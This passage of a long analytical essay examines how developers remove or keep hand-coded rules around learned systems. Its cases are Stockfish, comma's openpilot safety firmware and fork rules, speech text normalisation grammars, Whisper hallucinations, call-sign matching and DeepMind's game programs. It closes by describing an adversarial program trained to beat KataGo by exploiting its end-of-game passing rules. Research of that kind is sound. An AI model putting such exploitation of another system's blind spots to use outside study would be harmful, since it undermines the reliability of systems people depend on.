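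In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a forum thread from late July 2023, the programmers syzygy and Corbit (2023) discussed the deletion of the classical evaluation with the developer of ShashChess, an engine derived from Stockfish. He wanted to keep it as an option because it made a weakened engine play more like a person, which is useful for training human players. syzygy replied that he could keep it in his own version, and that if later changes to Stockfish made this difficult, that would only prove the maintainers were right to stop supporting it. The ShashChess developer did keep it, but only for his handicap mode. In an open-source project, then, a rule that the maintainers delete can survive in someone else's copy. Someone else can also delete a rule that the maintainers keep, which matters more for a car.

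The networks in Stockfish 16.1 only score positions. Hand-written code still generates the legal moves, recognises draws by repetition and under the fifty-move rule, and looks up solved endgames in tables. It also runs the alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. A badly trained network could make Stockfish play terribly, but its moves would still be legal because the search only considers moves that the hand-written code has generated. DeepMind's AlphaZero also searched with coded rules of chess, while its successor MuZero searched with a learned model of the game. Stockfish's remaining rules, none of which is there to prevent harm, are exact and take little compute, so a learned approximation would offer little.

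### How comma removed openpilot's driving rules

openpilot runs on a small device with cameras, which the owner mounts on the windscreen and plugs into the car. It takes over lane-keeping and, in many models, cruise control. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) recounts that George Hotz, who founded comma in 2015, cancelled an earlier product when NHTSA asked for information about it, and published the software as open source instead. openpilot is a level 2 system, which means that it can steer and control speed but the driver has to supervise it at all times.

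In earlier versions of openpilot, a neural network found the painted lane lines and hand-written code planned a path between them, with a learned path as a backup where the lines were unclear. In 2022, release 0.8.15 made "laneless" steering the default. The model now predicted from video where a human driver would go, and no part of openpilot's driving logic used the positions of the lane lines. comma, openpilot's developer, had never explicitly taught the model about lanes, intersections or traffic rules. Although the release dropped the hand-coded rule about this road convention, it added a hand-coded controller, based on the physics of tyres, to calculate how much torque the steering wheel needs.

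The next part removed was the model-predictive controller (MPC), a program that repeatedly calculates the best way to move over the next few seconds while penalising things like sudden changes in acceleration. openpilot needed it because the model predicted where a human driver would be, which might be half a metre to the side of the car's actual position. The MPC planned a smooth path to that position. According to comma's *openpilot 0.10*, it needed careful tuning to be aggressive enough but not too aggressive.

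comma removed the steering MPC in two steps. During the 0.9 series, it took the controller out of the software in the car but continued to use it in training, where it calculated the actions that the model should copy. In release 0.10, comma removed it from training as well. For this competence rule, the move into training was only a stage on the way to deletion.

A world model, a neural network that predicts how a driving scene will develop, replaced the MPC as the teacher. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe how this works:

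1. A simulated car drifts away from the path that a human driver took in a recording.
2. The world model, which has access to a later part of the recording, works out how the car should return to where the human driver ended up.
3. The driving model, which can't see the future, learns to choose the same actions from the camera images so far.

The training target is human driving throughout. The method has no explicit penalty for hitting something or breaking a traffic law, so comma, unlike TerraZero's developers, did not turn safety rules into training penalties.

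Goff and colleagues tested the steering in a separate simulator. The model trained with the world model passed all 24 tests of returning to a normal lane position and 19 of 20 lane-change tests. A model trained only to imitate recorded drives passed 5 of the 24 and 8 of the 20. But the imitation model predicted the human driver's path more accurately on held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.361 against 0.394. Accuracy on recordings was therefore a poor guide to how well a model could recover from its own mistakes.

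Comma then released the world-model version to openpilot users and collected about 40,000 trips. openpilot was in control for 52 percent of the distance, compared with 48 percent for a model trained in an older simulator. These figures measure how much drivers used the system, not whether it was safer. Stockfish's maintainers had a direct measure of how their deletion affected the engine's play, but comma's paper includes no comparable measure of crashes.

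That older simulator was the last large hand-coded part of training. It took a real image and its depth map and redrew the scene as if the car were somewhere else. The redrawn images had visible flaws that grew with distance from the original position, and the driving model learned to infer the correct steering from them. comma could fix this only by adding more hand-coded rules to the simulator or limiting how much information the driving model extracted from each image. The simulator also couldn't show large speed changes, so the models didn't reliably choose a reasonable speed on highways. comma's *openpilot 0.11* introduced a model trained entirely in a learned simulator built from 2.5 million minutes of driving video. An outside technical history, *comma.ai openpilot*, dates release 0.10 to August 2025 and release 0.11 to March 2026.

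| Hand-coded part | What comma did | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-line planning | Stopped using it by default | 0.8.15 |
| MPC for steering | Moved it from the car into training | 0.9 series |
| MPC for steering | Removed it from training | 0.10 |
| MPC for speed, Experimental mode | Removed it | 0.10 |
| Simulator that redraws real images | Replaced it with a learned simulator | 0.11 |
| Rule for following the car ahead, Chill mode | Kept it | Still in 0.11 |
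| Safety firmware | Kept it and revised it | Still in 0.11 |

### The rule for following the car ahead

openpilot has two driving modes. Chill mode is the default, and Experimental mode tries out features that comma doesn't yet consider ready for it. The learned model steers in both, but *openpilot 0.9.0* gave it control of speed only in Experimental mode. There it drives at the speed it predicts a human would choose, which includes slowing for bends and stopping at traffic lights.

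In Chill mode, a classical policy controls speed, holding the speed the driver has set and slowing down for the car ahead. The field trial by Goff and colleagues also used this policy, so its result about driving without hand-coded rules applies only to steering. In its notes for release 0.10, comma said it planned to replace the classical policy with the learned one. Release 0.11 still included the classical policy, but comma reported that users of its test version now preferred Experimental mode.

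The policy needs the distance and speed of the car ahead, so comma has kept a part of the network that estimates them. The network also still outputs lane lines and road edges, but only for the display. A programmer could therefore still write a rule about lane lines, although openpilot's steering does not use them.

The car ahead can be hard to detect when it has stopped. While preparing release 0.10, comma found that a filter had excluded 78 percent of low-speed frames from its training data for detecting the car ahead. It changed the filter, which reduced the share excluded to 52 percent, and tested the new model in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car. A hand-coded rule had survived, but how well it worked depended on how a learned component was trained.

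Since release 0.9.8, the learned model has also been able to restrain the hand-coded classical policy, which reverses the usual outer envelope. For example, if the car ahead changes lanes just before a red light, the classical policy detects no car ahead and accelerates towards the driver's chosen speed. The learned model can block that acceleration if it predicts that a human wouldn't press the accelerator.

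comma's deletions are different from Tesla's removal of driving code, because openpilot's classical speed control had no rule for stop signs or red lights to delete. In Chill mode, stopping for them was the driver's job. comma mainly removed competence rules, such as how to place the car between two lines and how to return to a path smoothly. Its safety constraints were on a different chip.

### The safety firmware

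Every command from openpilot to the car passes through the panda, a microcontroller that runs a small program comma writes in C. comma describes this program in *opendbc*, the documentation for its car-interface code. After starting up, the panda sends nothing to the car until openpilot selects a safety mode. A variable called `controls_allowed` determines whether the panda passes on commands to steer, accelerate or brake. It becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels cruise control or presses the brake.

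The firmware also limits how strongly openpilot can steer, accelerate and brake. According to comma's *Safety*, the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. The limits come from two international standards for driver assistance, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. Under the steering limits, openpilot would need 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car 1 metre sideways.

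If the sideways acceleration a were constant, the distance moved in time t would be ½at², so the limit corresponds to

a = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 m/s².

At that rate, the car would move about 2.8 metres sideways, most of the way into the next lane, if the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond. The limit gives an attentive driver with hands near the wheel a chance to correct a bad command, but not someone who is reading a message.

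These checks use only the pedals, the state of cruise control, the car's motion and the command itself. None of them refers to a lane, a sign or another vehicle, so comma could replace the entire driving model without removing any variable that the firmware uses. This is partly why the firmware survived.

comma tests this code more strictly than most of openpilot. Automatic tools check it against MISRA C:2012, a set of coding rules for safety-related software, and separate tests cover each supported car variant. The tests have to run every line of the safety code. comma also uses mutation testing, which deliberately introduces small errors and checks that the tests notice them. For example, if a mutation reversed the brake rule so that pressing the pedal allowed control, at least one test should fail. This is thorough testing, but it is not a formal proof like the one for the car-following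 part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

The notes for release 0.11 say "The best dependencies are the ones you delete", and comma's developers seem as keen on deleting code as Stockfish's. However, they kept the safety tests and made them faster to run. They replaced an outside mutation-testing tool that took 45 minutes with their own, which takes 30 seconds. They also cut the running time of the safety tests by 31 percent by concentrating on values close to each limit, since the checks are mostly comparisons with a threshold. Stockfish's classical evaluation was removed because of the work needed to maintain it, and a small rule with fast tests is much less likely to be removed for that reason.

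The limits have changed over time. In release 0.9.8, comma raised the limit on how fast some Fords could turn the steering wheel at low speed. For other Fords, which allow more steering torque, it added a limit on how sharply the car could turn at a given speed.

### Conditions for modified versions

Anyone may copy and change openpilot under its licence, and many owners run modified versions, known as forks. comma can't stop a fork's developers from editing the firmware, but it forbids them to disable or weaken either driver monitoring, which uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention, or the checks for excessive actuation. If they change the safety code, they can't use the openpilot trademark, and their version must still pass the full set of safety tests, plus new tests for their changes.

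comma bans forks that break these rules, and their users, from its servers. It also offers an incentive, because it accepts driving data for training from forks that follow its guidelines. A ban would not in itself stop a modified program from steering a car. The released firmware leaves out some of the more permissive modes, such as one called `SAFETY_ALLOUTPUT`, but a user can compile a version that includes them. For forks, then, the envelope survives by agreement as much as by design.

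### Does openpilot's safety depend on the neural network?

In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else running on the main device. It invites users to experiment with the models, tuning and controls as long as they leave the panda code and driver monitoring alone.

Much of this is correct. If someone replaced the driving model with a random number generator, the firmware would still prevent the car from swerving faster than the limit, and pressing the brake would still end openpilot's control. The argument is the same as for Simplex, except that openpilot falls back to the driver instead of a verified controller.

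comma's safety model also requires the driver to pay attention at all times, and the firmware can't ensure this. That is the job of driver monitoring, which runs on the main device and relies on a neural network of its own. comma's request that users leave it alone is hard to square with the claim that nothing on that device matters for safety. According to comma's own *Limitations*, driver monitoring can't always detect that a driver is tired or inattentive, and darkness, bright light or a blocked camera can stop it from working properly.

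comma has to balance missed warnings against false ones here, just as the designer of a safety filter does. In 2026 it began allowing drivers to turn their heads further while steering through a bend, which removed about 7 percent of all alerts. It also trained a better phone detector, using labels from a large model that interprets images and text. On 71 devices, the detector found that drivers used their phones significantly less with openpilot engaged after the change than before it. Those drivers may have become more attentive because of a learned component, which again makes safety depend on one.

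The claim also rests on the idea that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a level 2 system. An openpilot car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) would reach a stopped lorry 100 metres ahead in 3.3 seconds. If the driving model fails to detect the lorry and sends no command to brake or steer, it breaks none of the firmware's limits, and the car is safe only if the driver intervenes. The firmware would also let a car continue towards a pedestrian, because it receives no camera images and has no variable for a person in the road.

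The limits can also restrict a correct response. Suppose that the model does notice the lorry at 100 metres, but the firmware allows no more than 3.5 m/s² of braking. Even with no delay, the car would hit the lorry at

√(30² − 2 × 3.5 × 100) ≈ 14 m/s,

or about 51 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop it in 56 metres. The restriction has a purpose, because comma warns that openpilot sometimes brakes for no reason, and gentle false braking is less likely to cause a crash from behind. It means that the driver or some other system has to supply the emergency braking.

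In many cars, that other system is the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking. In *Integration with Stock Features*, comma states that openpilot should preserve it, and comma lists its own emergency braking only among the longer-term goals for its car-interface code. The carmaker therefore supplies the hand-coded constraint most relevant to a stopped lorry, if the car has one.

In technical usage, "functional safety" refers to harm caused by malfunctions, such as a faulty chip or a software bug. A network that works as its developers built it but fails to recognise a lorry hasn't malfunctioned in this sense. This narrow definition makes comma's claim more defensible, but it excludes one of the main ways a driver-assistance system can kill someone.

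Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes of this kind on 21 September 2026. It covers five cases in which cars with comma devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". It also pointed to comma's advertising of "hands free driving", which is in tension with a safety model that needs an alert driver.

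The investigation is preliminary, and NHTSA has not found a defect or established which software each car was running. Infobae reports that in a fatal crash in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car standing in the left lane with its emergency lights on. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. NHTSA plans to evaluate the devices' "safeguards" as well as their performance, according to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*. The conditions comma sets for forks cover driver monitoring and excessive actuation but not the detection of stopped vehicles, so a fork that meets them all could still hit a stopped car.

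## Experiments with rules around learned speech systems

Speech researchers can run the same sentences through a system with and without a protective rule, because misreadings in a laboratory harm nobody. Their most direct experiments are on text normalisation, the step in which a speech synthesiser turns "£5" or "3 kg" into words. They test a small grammar that stops a neural network from reading pounds as euros.

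### What disappeared from speech recognition

Speech recognisers built on hidden Markov models used a pronunciation dictionary to split each word into phonemes, a set of states for the beginning, middle and end of each phoneme, and a separate language model to estimate which words were likely to follow one another. End-to-end recognisers use a single network to turn audio into text, so they need neither the dictionary nor the phoneme states, and many also do without the separate language model. The hand-written parts of the older recognisers were competence rules.

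A conventional speech recogniser produced "two twenty one b baker street", and hand-written rules turned the number into "221b". *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (2018) describes a recogniser that instead learns from training examples to write the digits itself. Its developers had too few recordings that contained numbers, so they synthesised 5 million and used them for about a tenth of the training.

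### Misreadings that a listener can't detect

Speech synthesis needs the opposite conversion, and the correct reading depends on context. For example, people say "one hundred twenty three" when 123 is a number of pages, but usually shorten it to "one twenty three" when it is a house number. Google's normalisation program, Kestrel, handles such cases mostly with hand-written grammars.

Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of mistake in *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*. If a synthesiser reads "45 km" as "forty five kilometer", the listener still understands. If it reads "thirty five kilometers", the listener gets a false distance and may have no way of noticing. They call this second kind of mistake an unrecoverable error.

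Kestrel's grammars are mainly competence rules, because they choose the reading by themselves. A covering grammar lists every acceptable reading of a piece of text and leaves the choice to a neural network, so it works as an outer envelope. It is a safety constraint only in a mild sense. Zhang and colleagues give the example of spoken directions that send a driver to the wrong address. A misread drug dose would be worse, but in their experiments they counted wrong readings rather than injuries.

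### How a covering grammar restricts a network

Engineers write a covering grammar as a finite-state transducer, a set of states joined by arrows. Each arrow reads a piece of the input and writes a piece of the output, and every complete path through the arrows is one permitted reading. The synthesiser then works as follows:

1. The grammar takes "3 kg" and lists "three kilogram" and "three kilograms".
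2. The network gives a probability to every word that could come next.
3. The decoder, which picks the words, rules out any word that can't continue a listed reading. After "three", it can't choose "kilometers".
4. If the grammar doesn't recognise the text, the network chooses freely.

The last step is a weakness. Where a Simplex filter would switch to its fallback controller, this one simply stops filtering.

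The decoder also has to avoid disturbing choices that the grammar leaves open. Zhang and colleagues work through an example for "123" in which only "one two three" and "one twenty three" are permitted. The network gives each a probability of 0.4. It then gives a probability of 0.5 to stopping after "one two three" and 0.9 to stopping after "one twenty three", so the complete readings score

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

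The second reading should win. But if the decoder deletes the forbidden words and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, the two readings tie at 0.5, because stopping is the only permitted continuation in both cases and its probability becomes 1. The solution is to calculate the network's probabilities over all words before removing the forbidden ones.

### What an average accuracy can hide

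Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, tested how well networks could learn the task without a grammar. The training data came from Kestrel, the system of hand-written rules that the networks might replace. Sproat and Jaitly ran 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia and 290 million words of Russian through it and used its output as the correct answers.

One of their networks scored 99.3 percent on a test of 92,447 English words, numbers and punctuation marks. About 92.7 percent of these items were ordinary words, which the network only had to leave unchanged, or punctuation, which it mostly had to treat as silence. The test contained 37 sums of money, and the network got four of them wrong. Its errors included reading "£900 million" as "nine hundred million euros". Misreading all 37 would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.04 percentage points.

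A better network, which received each item with three words of context on either side, reached 99.7 percent accuracy. It still read "2 mA" (two milliamperes) as "two million liters". Sproat and Jaitly suggest that such errors arise because networks are good at grouping words that occur in similar contexts. Grouping pounds with euros, for example, helps with many language tasks but not with reading a price.

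### Tests with and without the grammar

The filter that Sproat and Jaitly added had only about 150 lines, half of them usable for any language, plus lists of about 450 expressions for money and measurements. Zhang and colleagues later learned most of their grammar from data, including the number names, which took about 300 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct readings in both studies. "New" means that the exact expressions had not occurred in training.

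| Study and test | Network alone | Network with grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Sproat and Jaitly, English measurements | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| Sproat and Jaitly, English money | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| Sproat and Jaitly, new English measurements | 96.1 | 97.9 |
| Sproat and Jaitly, new English money | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Sproat and Jaitly, new Russian measurements | 87.7 | 85.6 |
| Sproat and Jaitly, new Russian money | 83.2 | 79.6 |
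| Zhang and colleagues, later English measurements | 73.3 | 88.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, later English money | 89.8 | 92.4 |

The grammar filter made no difference to new English sums of money, mostly because the grammar didn't recognise the expressions that the network got wrong. The filter's apparent harm in Russian came largely from faults in the answer key. Of the 50 readings that apparently got worse, 34 were well-formed measurements that Kestrel had wrongly turned into silence in the key. In most of the others, Kestrel had corrected a Wikipedia contributor's grammar and the filter had not. The filter clearly helped in another 67 cases, for example by restoring "ten kilonewtons" where the network had produced "ten kiloliters".

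Accuracy rose most, from 73.3 to 88.5 percent, where the test differed from the training data. Google had changed how Kestrel divided up text, so the network now received "5 kilograms" as one item, which was rare in its training data. The grammar had a rule for measurements in general and was much less affected. Overall accuracy on the same test rose only from 99.17 to 99.22 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also had people correct the answers for a separate test of 540,000 items. The network alone differed from the corrected answers 4,410 times, and adding the grammar reduced this to 4,330. The grammar removed less than 2 percent of the differences, but all 80 were unrecoverable errors, such as reading €90 million as dollars. Many of the remaining differences were acceptable readings or annotator mistakes. The true error rate was about 0.28 percent, compared with an estimated 0.67 percent for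 Kestrel.

By that count the learned system was better than the hand-written one. But it read "II" as "the third" and, in a rare case, "but" as "Sunday", which Kestrel would never do. Whether the network is an improvement therefore depends on how much worse a bizarre error is than an ordinary one. The grammar can be wrong too, and in one case a mistake it had learned turned "4 kg" into "four grams".

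Hobbs and colleagues regard the use of safety filters during training as an open question, and these experiments offer a little evidence on it. Adding the grammar to training, rather than using it only in decoding, lowered sentence accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on the later English test and 0.9 on the Russian one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training with the grammar led the network to fit the training data too closely.

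### A grammar that proposes every reading

*Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization* (Bakhturina, Zhang and Ginsburg, 2022) applies the rules before the learned model. A grammar proposes all the readings, and a language model picks the one that best fits the sentence. The model can choose only from the readings the grammar proposes. For "The train leaves on 1/4", these are "January fourth", "one quarter" and "one divided by four".

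They compared this hybrid with a grammar that ignores context and with a purely neural system. The figures are percentages of sentences read correctly.

| Test | Sentences | Grammar alone | Neural system | Grammar with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous cases | 231 | 68.8 | 55.4 | 94.4 |
| Wikipedia text | 7,551 | 97.3 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Audiobook text | 7,677 | 98.7 | 90.4 | 99.0 |

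The neural system ranked first only on the Wikipedia text, which came from the same collection as its 800,000 training sentences. On audiobooks, its accuracy dropped by almost nine points. It also read "10001" as "one hundred thousand one", an error that the hybrid's grammar prevents.

The hybrid's typical failures are milder because text stays close to its written form when its grammar lacks a rule, whereas the network can output anything when a covering grammar lacks one. For example, the hybrid's grammar had no rule for "75F", so it said "seventy five F" instead of "seventy five degrees Fahrenheit". It also read "Henry III" as "Henry three".

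### Speech synthesis without a separate grammar

Engineers use a covering grammar to check a system's output words against the permitted readings. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a single network turning raw text directly into sound would give them no words to check, so they could only add training examples and hope they worked. This was a reason to expect industry to keep normalisation as a separate step, at least in the near term.

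By 2025 some developers had removed the rule-based normaliser. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a synthesiser from Alibaba that takes raw text, because hand-written rules kept failing to cover special symbols. Alibaba still used its old normaliser to help produce training data. The normaliser converted written text into words, an earlier synthesiser turned them into audio, and the new model learned to match the original text to that audio. A large language model produced more examples in a similar way. Comma's steering controller was likewise removed from the product but still used in training.

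The later *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* report gives error rates for this approach. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six synthesisers on 1,375 difficult expressions in English and Chinese. A speech recogniser transcribed the audio, and a language model compared each transcript with a human-written list of acceptable readings. The table shows the percentage of expressions read correctly.

| Synthesiser | English, all | English money | English units and formulas | Chinese, all | Chinese money | Chinese units and formulas |
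|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 65.7 | 82.8 | 45.1 | 68.7 | 43.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 60.5 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 57.0 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 54.2 | 77.0 | 32.2 | 59.3 | 40.5 | 12.4 |
| VoxCPM2 | 48.6 | 51.0 | 25.2 | 55.4 | 33.8 | 15.2 |
| Dots.TTS | 46.9 | 49.5 | 27.5 | 38.6 | 28.4 | 3.8 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 7.4 | 10.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Even the best system failed on about one in six English money expressions and more than half of the Chinese ones. LongCat's scores are so low that it is presumably designed for text that another program has already normalised. These failure rates are far higher than those on Wikipedia, but the test consists of hard cases, including chemical formulas and email addresses. The test also doesn't compare the same synthesiser with and without a grammar in front of it, so it measures how often systems without a separate grammar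 fail, but not how many of those failures a grammar would prevent.

Commercial services vary just as widely. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (Luo, 2026) gave seven of them raw Chinese news sentences and let each provider apply its own internal normalisation. A panel of three speech recognisers confirmed between 24.4 and 87.9 percent of expressions as correct, depending on the service. Sports scores were hardest, because many services read "96-91" as a range. Microsoft's Azure had no confirmed errors in 992 expressions, although the recognisers couldn't settle 242 of them. Google's service had 255 confirmed errors. The providers don't reveal how much of this behaviour comes from hand-coded rules, so the ranking can't show whether keeping those rules helps.

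Other developers keep a separate step but change what performs it. *Building and Evaluating Fixed-Voice Thai TTS from Synthetic Speech* (2026) uses a language model to write out difficult text before synthesis, along with better pronunciation rules. Together, these changes raised accuracy on key words from 68.9 to 70.0 percent without retraining the synthesiser. The gain is small, but it shows a practical advantage of keeping the step separate, since engineers can correct it on its own. Some developers also still write grammars by hand, and *THA* (2026) presents a new one for Khmer.

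### When the hand-written rule is wrong

Rules can cause errors in text that the network would have read correctly. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) reports that WeText, a rule-based normaliser, turned "$1,890.125375" into "one thousand eight hundred and ninety point one dollars" followed by a separate number in the tens of thousands. Using a language model as the normaliser avoided many but not all such problems. *A Chat About Boring Problems* (Zhang, Bartley and colleagues, 2023) found that normalisation with GPT models made about 40 percent fewer errors than production systems.

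The best evidence that learned systems may no longer need the rule comes from Richard Sproat, one of its main advocates. In 2022 he challenged other researchers to normalise text with a purely neural system that made no unrecoverable errors. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) now consider one part of the problem, reading numbers, practically solved. They invented six languages with different number systems, so that no model could have seen them, and gave each model a few dozen examples. They then asked for 500 other numbers in each language, all below one million.

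Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages, and its apparent errors in the other two came from a bug in the researchers' grammar. They had meant to give the multiplier "one" a special word order, as some West African languages do, but their code applied it to every multiplier beginning with the digit 1, such as 163. Used as a covering grammar, that code would have blocked the more natural reading and enforced a strange one.

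This weakens the case for a grammar around the strongest models, but doesn't remove it. No real errors in 3,000 readings is still compatible with an error rate of up to about one in 1,000, which is too high for a bank that reads out millions of balances. The test also left out currencies, units and ambiguous context. Opus 4.8 is a very large model, whereas a speech synthesiser often has to be small and fast. The results for CosyVoice 3 and its successors suggest that smaller models are still far from this level of accuracy.

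### Recognisers that invent text

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, writes a transcript one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the audio and what it has already written. It may write a fluent sentence even when the audio contains no speech, a problem that is harder to fix with a grammar.

Whisper's program includes some hand-set checks. If the text is very repetitive, or if the network gave its words a low average probability, the program tries the passage again with more randomness. It treats a passage as silent if the network assigns a high probability to no speech and a low probability to the words. A short invented phrase can pass all of these checks if the network gives it a high probability. Most of the checks depend on the network's estimates, so they tend to fail when the network does. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by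 Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) reports that Whisper invented text and repeated itself despite these checks.

The best-known study of the harm is *Careless Whisper* by Koenecke and colleagues (2024). According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In 38 percent of those cases, the invented text was harmful, for example because it described violence, made up an association or implied false authority. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses, so people who speak haltingly are more likely to be affected.

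Hallucination rates are far higher for audio without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues found Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9 percent for the same version on a different set of recordings. The rate depends partly on recording length, so neither figure applies to Whisper in general.

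Newer recognisers built on language models have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four of them on noise, and they wrote text for 25.2 to 35.5 percent of the files. The paper's own model, trained to recognise when a signal is uncertain, wrote text for 4.5 percent.

The most successful remedies also work inside the learned component. Aparin and colleagues identified patterns in Whisper's internal activity that accompany invented text. Adjusting these patterns while the model ran cut the rate of invented text from 86.9 to 27.3 percent. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80 percent through retraining, with no loss of accuracy on real speech. Neither method guarantees that certain errors won't occur, as a covering grammar does wherever it applies.

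An outer envelope is difficult to build for transcription because almost any sentence could be a correct transcript of something. When the input is written text such as "£5", a program can read it exactly and list the right answers. With audio, a coded rule such as "no speech, no text" needs a speech detector, and good detectors are usually learned. Barański and colleagues tried a simpler filter, a list of the phrases that Whisper invents most often. Many of these are ordinary acknowledgements, so a filter that always deleted them would also delete them when someone had really said them.

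Whether such a check counts as safety-critical depends on how the transcript is used. An invented line is a nuisance in a video caption but could affect treatment in a patient's notes.

### Call signs in air traffic control

Air traffic control is the speech application with the clearest connection to physical safety. *ATCCaps* (2026) describes the radio exchanges between controllers and pilots as safety-critical and notes that a recogniser must preserve the details that determine what an instruction means. The most important detail is the call sign, which identifies the aircraft. Only a limited number of aircraft are in the area at any moment, and surveillance data lists their call signs. This gives engineers a short list of likely answers, which they don't have for ordinary speech.

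In *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication*, Nigmatulina, Braun and colleagues (2021) used a list of call signs from surveillance data to make those call signs more probable during recognition and again when choosing between possible transcripts. Accuracy on call signs rose by 28.4 percentage points, and the rate of wrong words within them fell by up to 74.2 percent. The method only favours the listed call signs, so the recogniser can still output one that isn't on the list.

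*A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) describes a stricter method. After recognition, a program compares the call sign with every entry on the list and picks the one that differs by the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions. The output is then always an aircraft in the radar data, but it may be the wrong one. If a controller addresses "Lufthansa three two one", which isn't yet on the list, while "Lufthansa three two seven" is, the program would replace the correct call sign with that of a different aircraft, and the result would look valid. Rejecting a poor match and asking the speaker to repeat the call sign would be safer, but would cause more interruptions.

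Although both methods apply to aviation, they are closer to competence rules than to safety constraints. They are meant to recognise more call signs correctly, and the 2023 system simulates a pilot in training exercises, where a mistake endangers no aircraft.

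## Experiments with rules in game-playing and simulated control

Board games and driving simulators allow stricter tests than speech does, because a program can play or drive thousands of times with a rule and then without it. The Go experiments add an opponent trained to get around the rule. The driving and robot experiments measure how much harm a safety filter prevents and how much it reduces performance.

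### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was only partly learned. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), it needed records of human games for its first stage of training, and the network that estimated who was winning received some hand-made Go features as input. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither and learned entirely from self-play. It beat the earlier program 100 games to none.

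*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games with a program called AlphaZero, which lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Up to this point, DeepMind had deleted only competence rules. AlphaZero still used hand-written code for the rules of each game.

MuZero replaced most of that code as well. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, list the places where AlphaZero's search relied on the rules and what MuZero does there instead:

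| Use of the rules in AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|
| Working out the position after an imagined move | A network predicts the next internal state |
| Excluding illegal moves deeper in the search | No exclusion |
| Recognising that an imagined game has ended | No special treatment |
| Excluding illegal moves from the actual next move | Kept |

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as playing without knowledge of the rules, but it still receives the legal moves for the real board position at the root of its search.

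The legality check survived at the root of the search partly because it is easy to do there, where the program can get the list of legal moves from the game itself. Deeper in the search, the program has only a list of learned numbers that doesn't have to correspond to a board. Illegal moves also matter less there, since they waste a little computation but don't break the rules of the real game.

The check at the root, the one rule that DeepMind kept, also makes the other checks unnecessary. Because this check stops MuZero from playing illegal moves, its training games contain none, and the network rapidly learns not to predict them. Without the root check, the network would have to learn legality some other way, such as from a penalty.

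Engineers sometimes also bring back hand-coded rules to improve performance. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has some hand-made inputs, including one that marks stones the opponent can capture in a standard sequence called a ladder. These inputs, together with other changes, let it train with far less computation than earlier AlphaZero-style programs.

### A passing rule that stopped one attack

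KataGo plays far better than any human on average, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found ways to beat it almost every time. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It never became good at Go, and human amateurs could beat it.

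The first attack exploited the way a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass in succession. Under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are obviously doomed. The adversary secured one corner and scattered doomed stones through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and the adversary won on points. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

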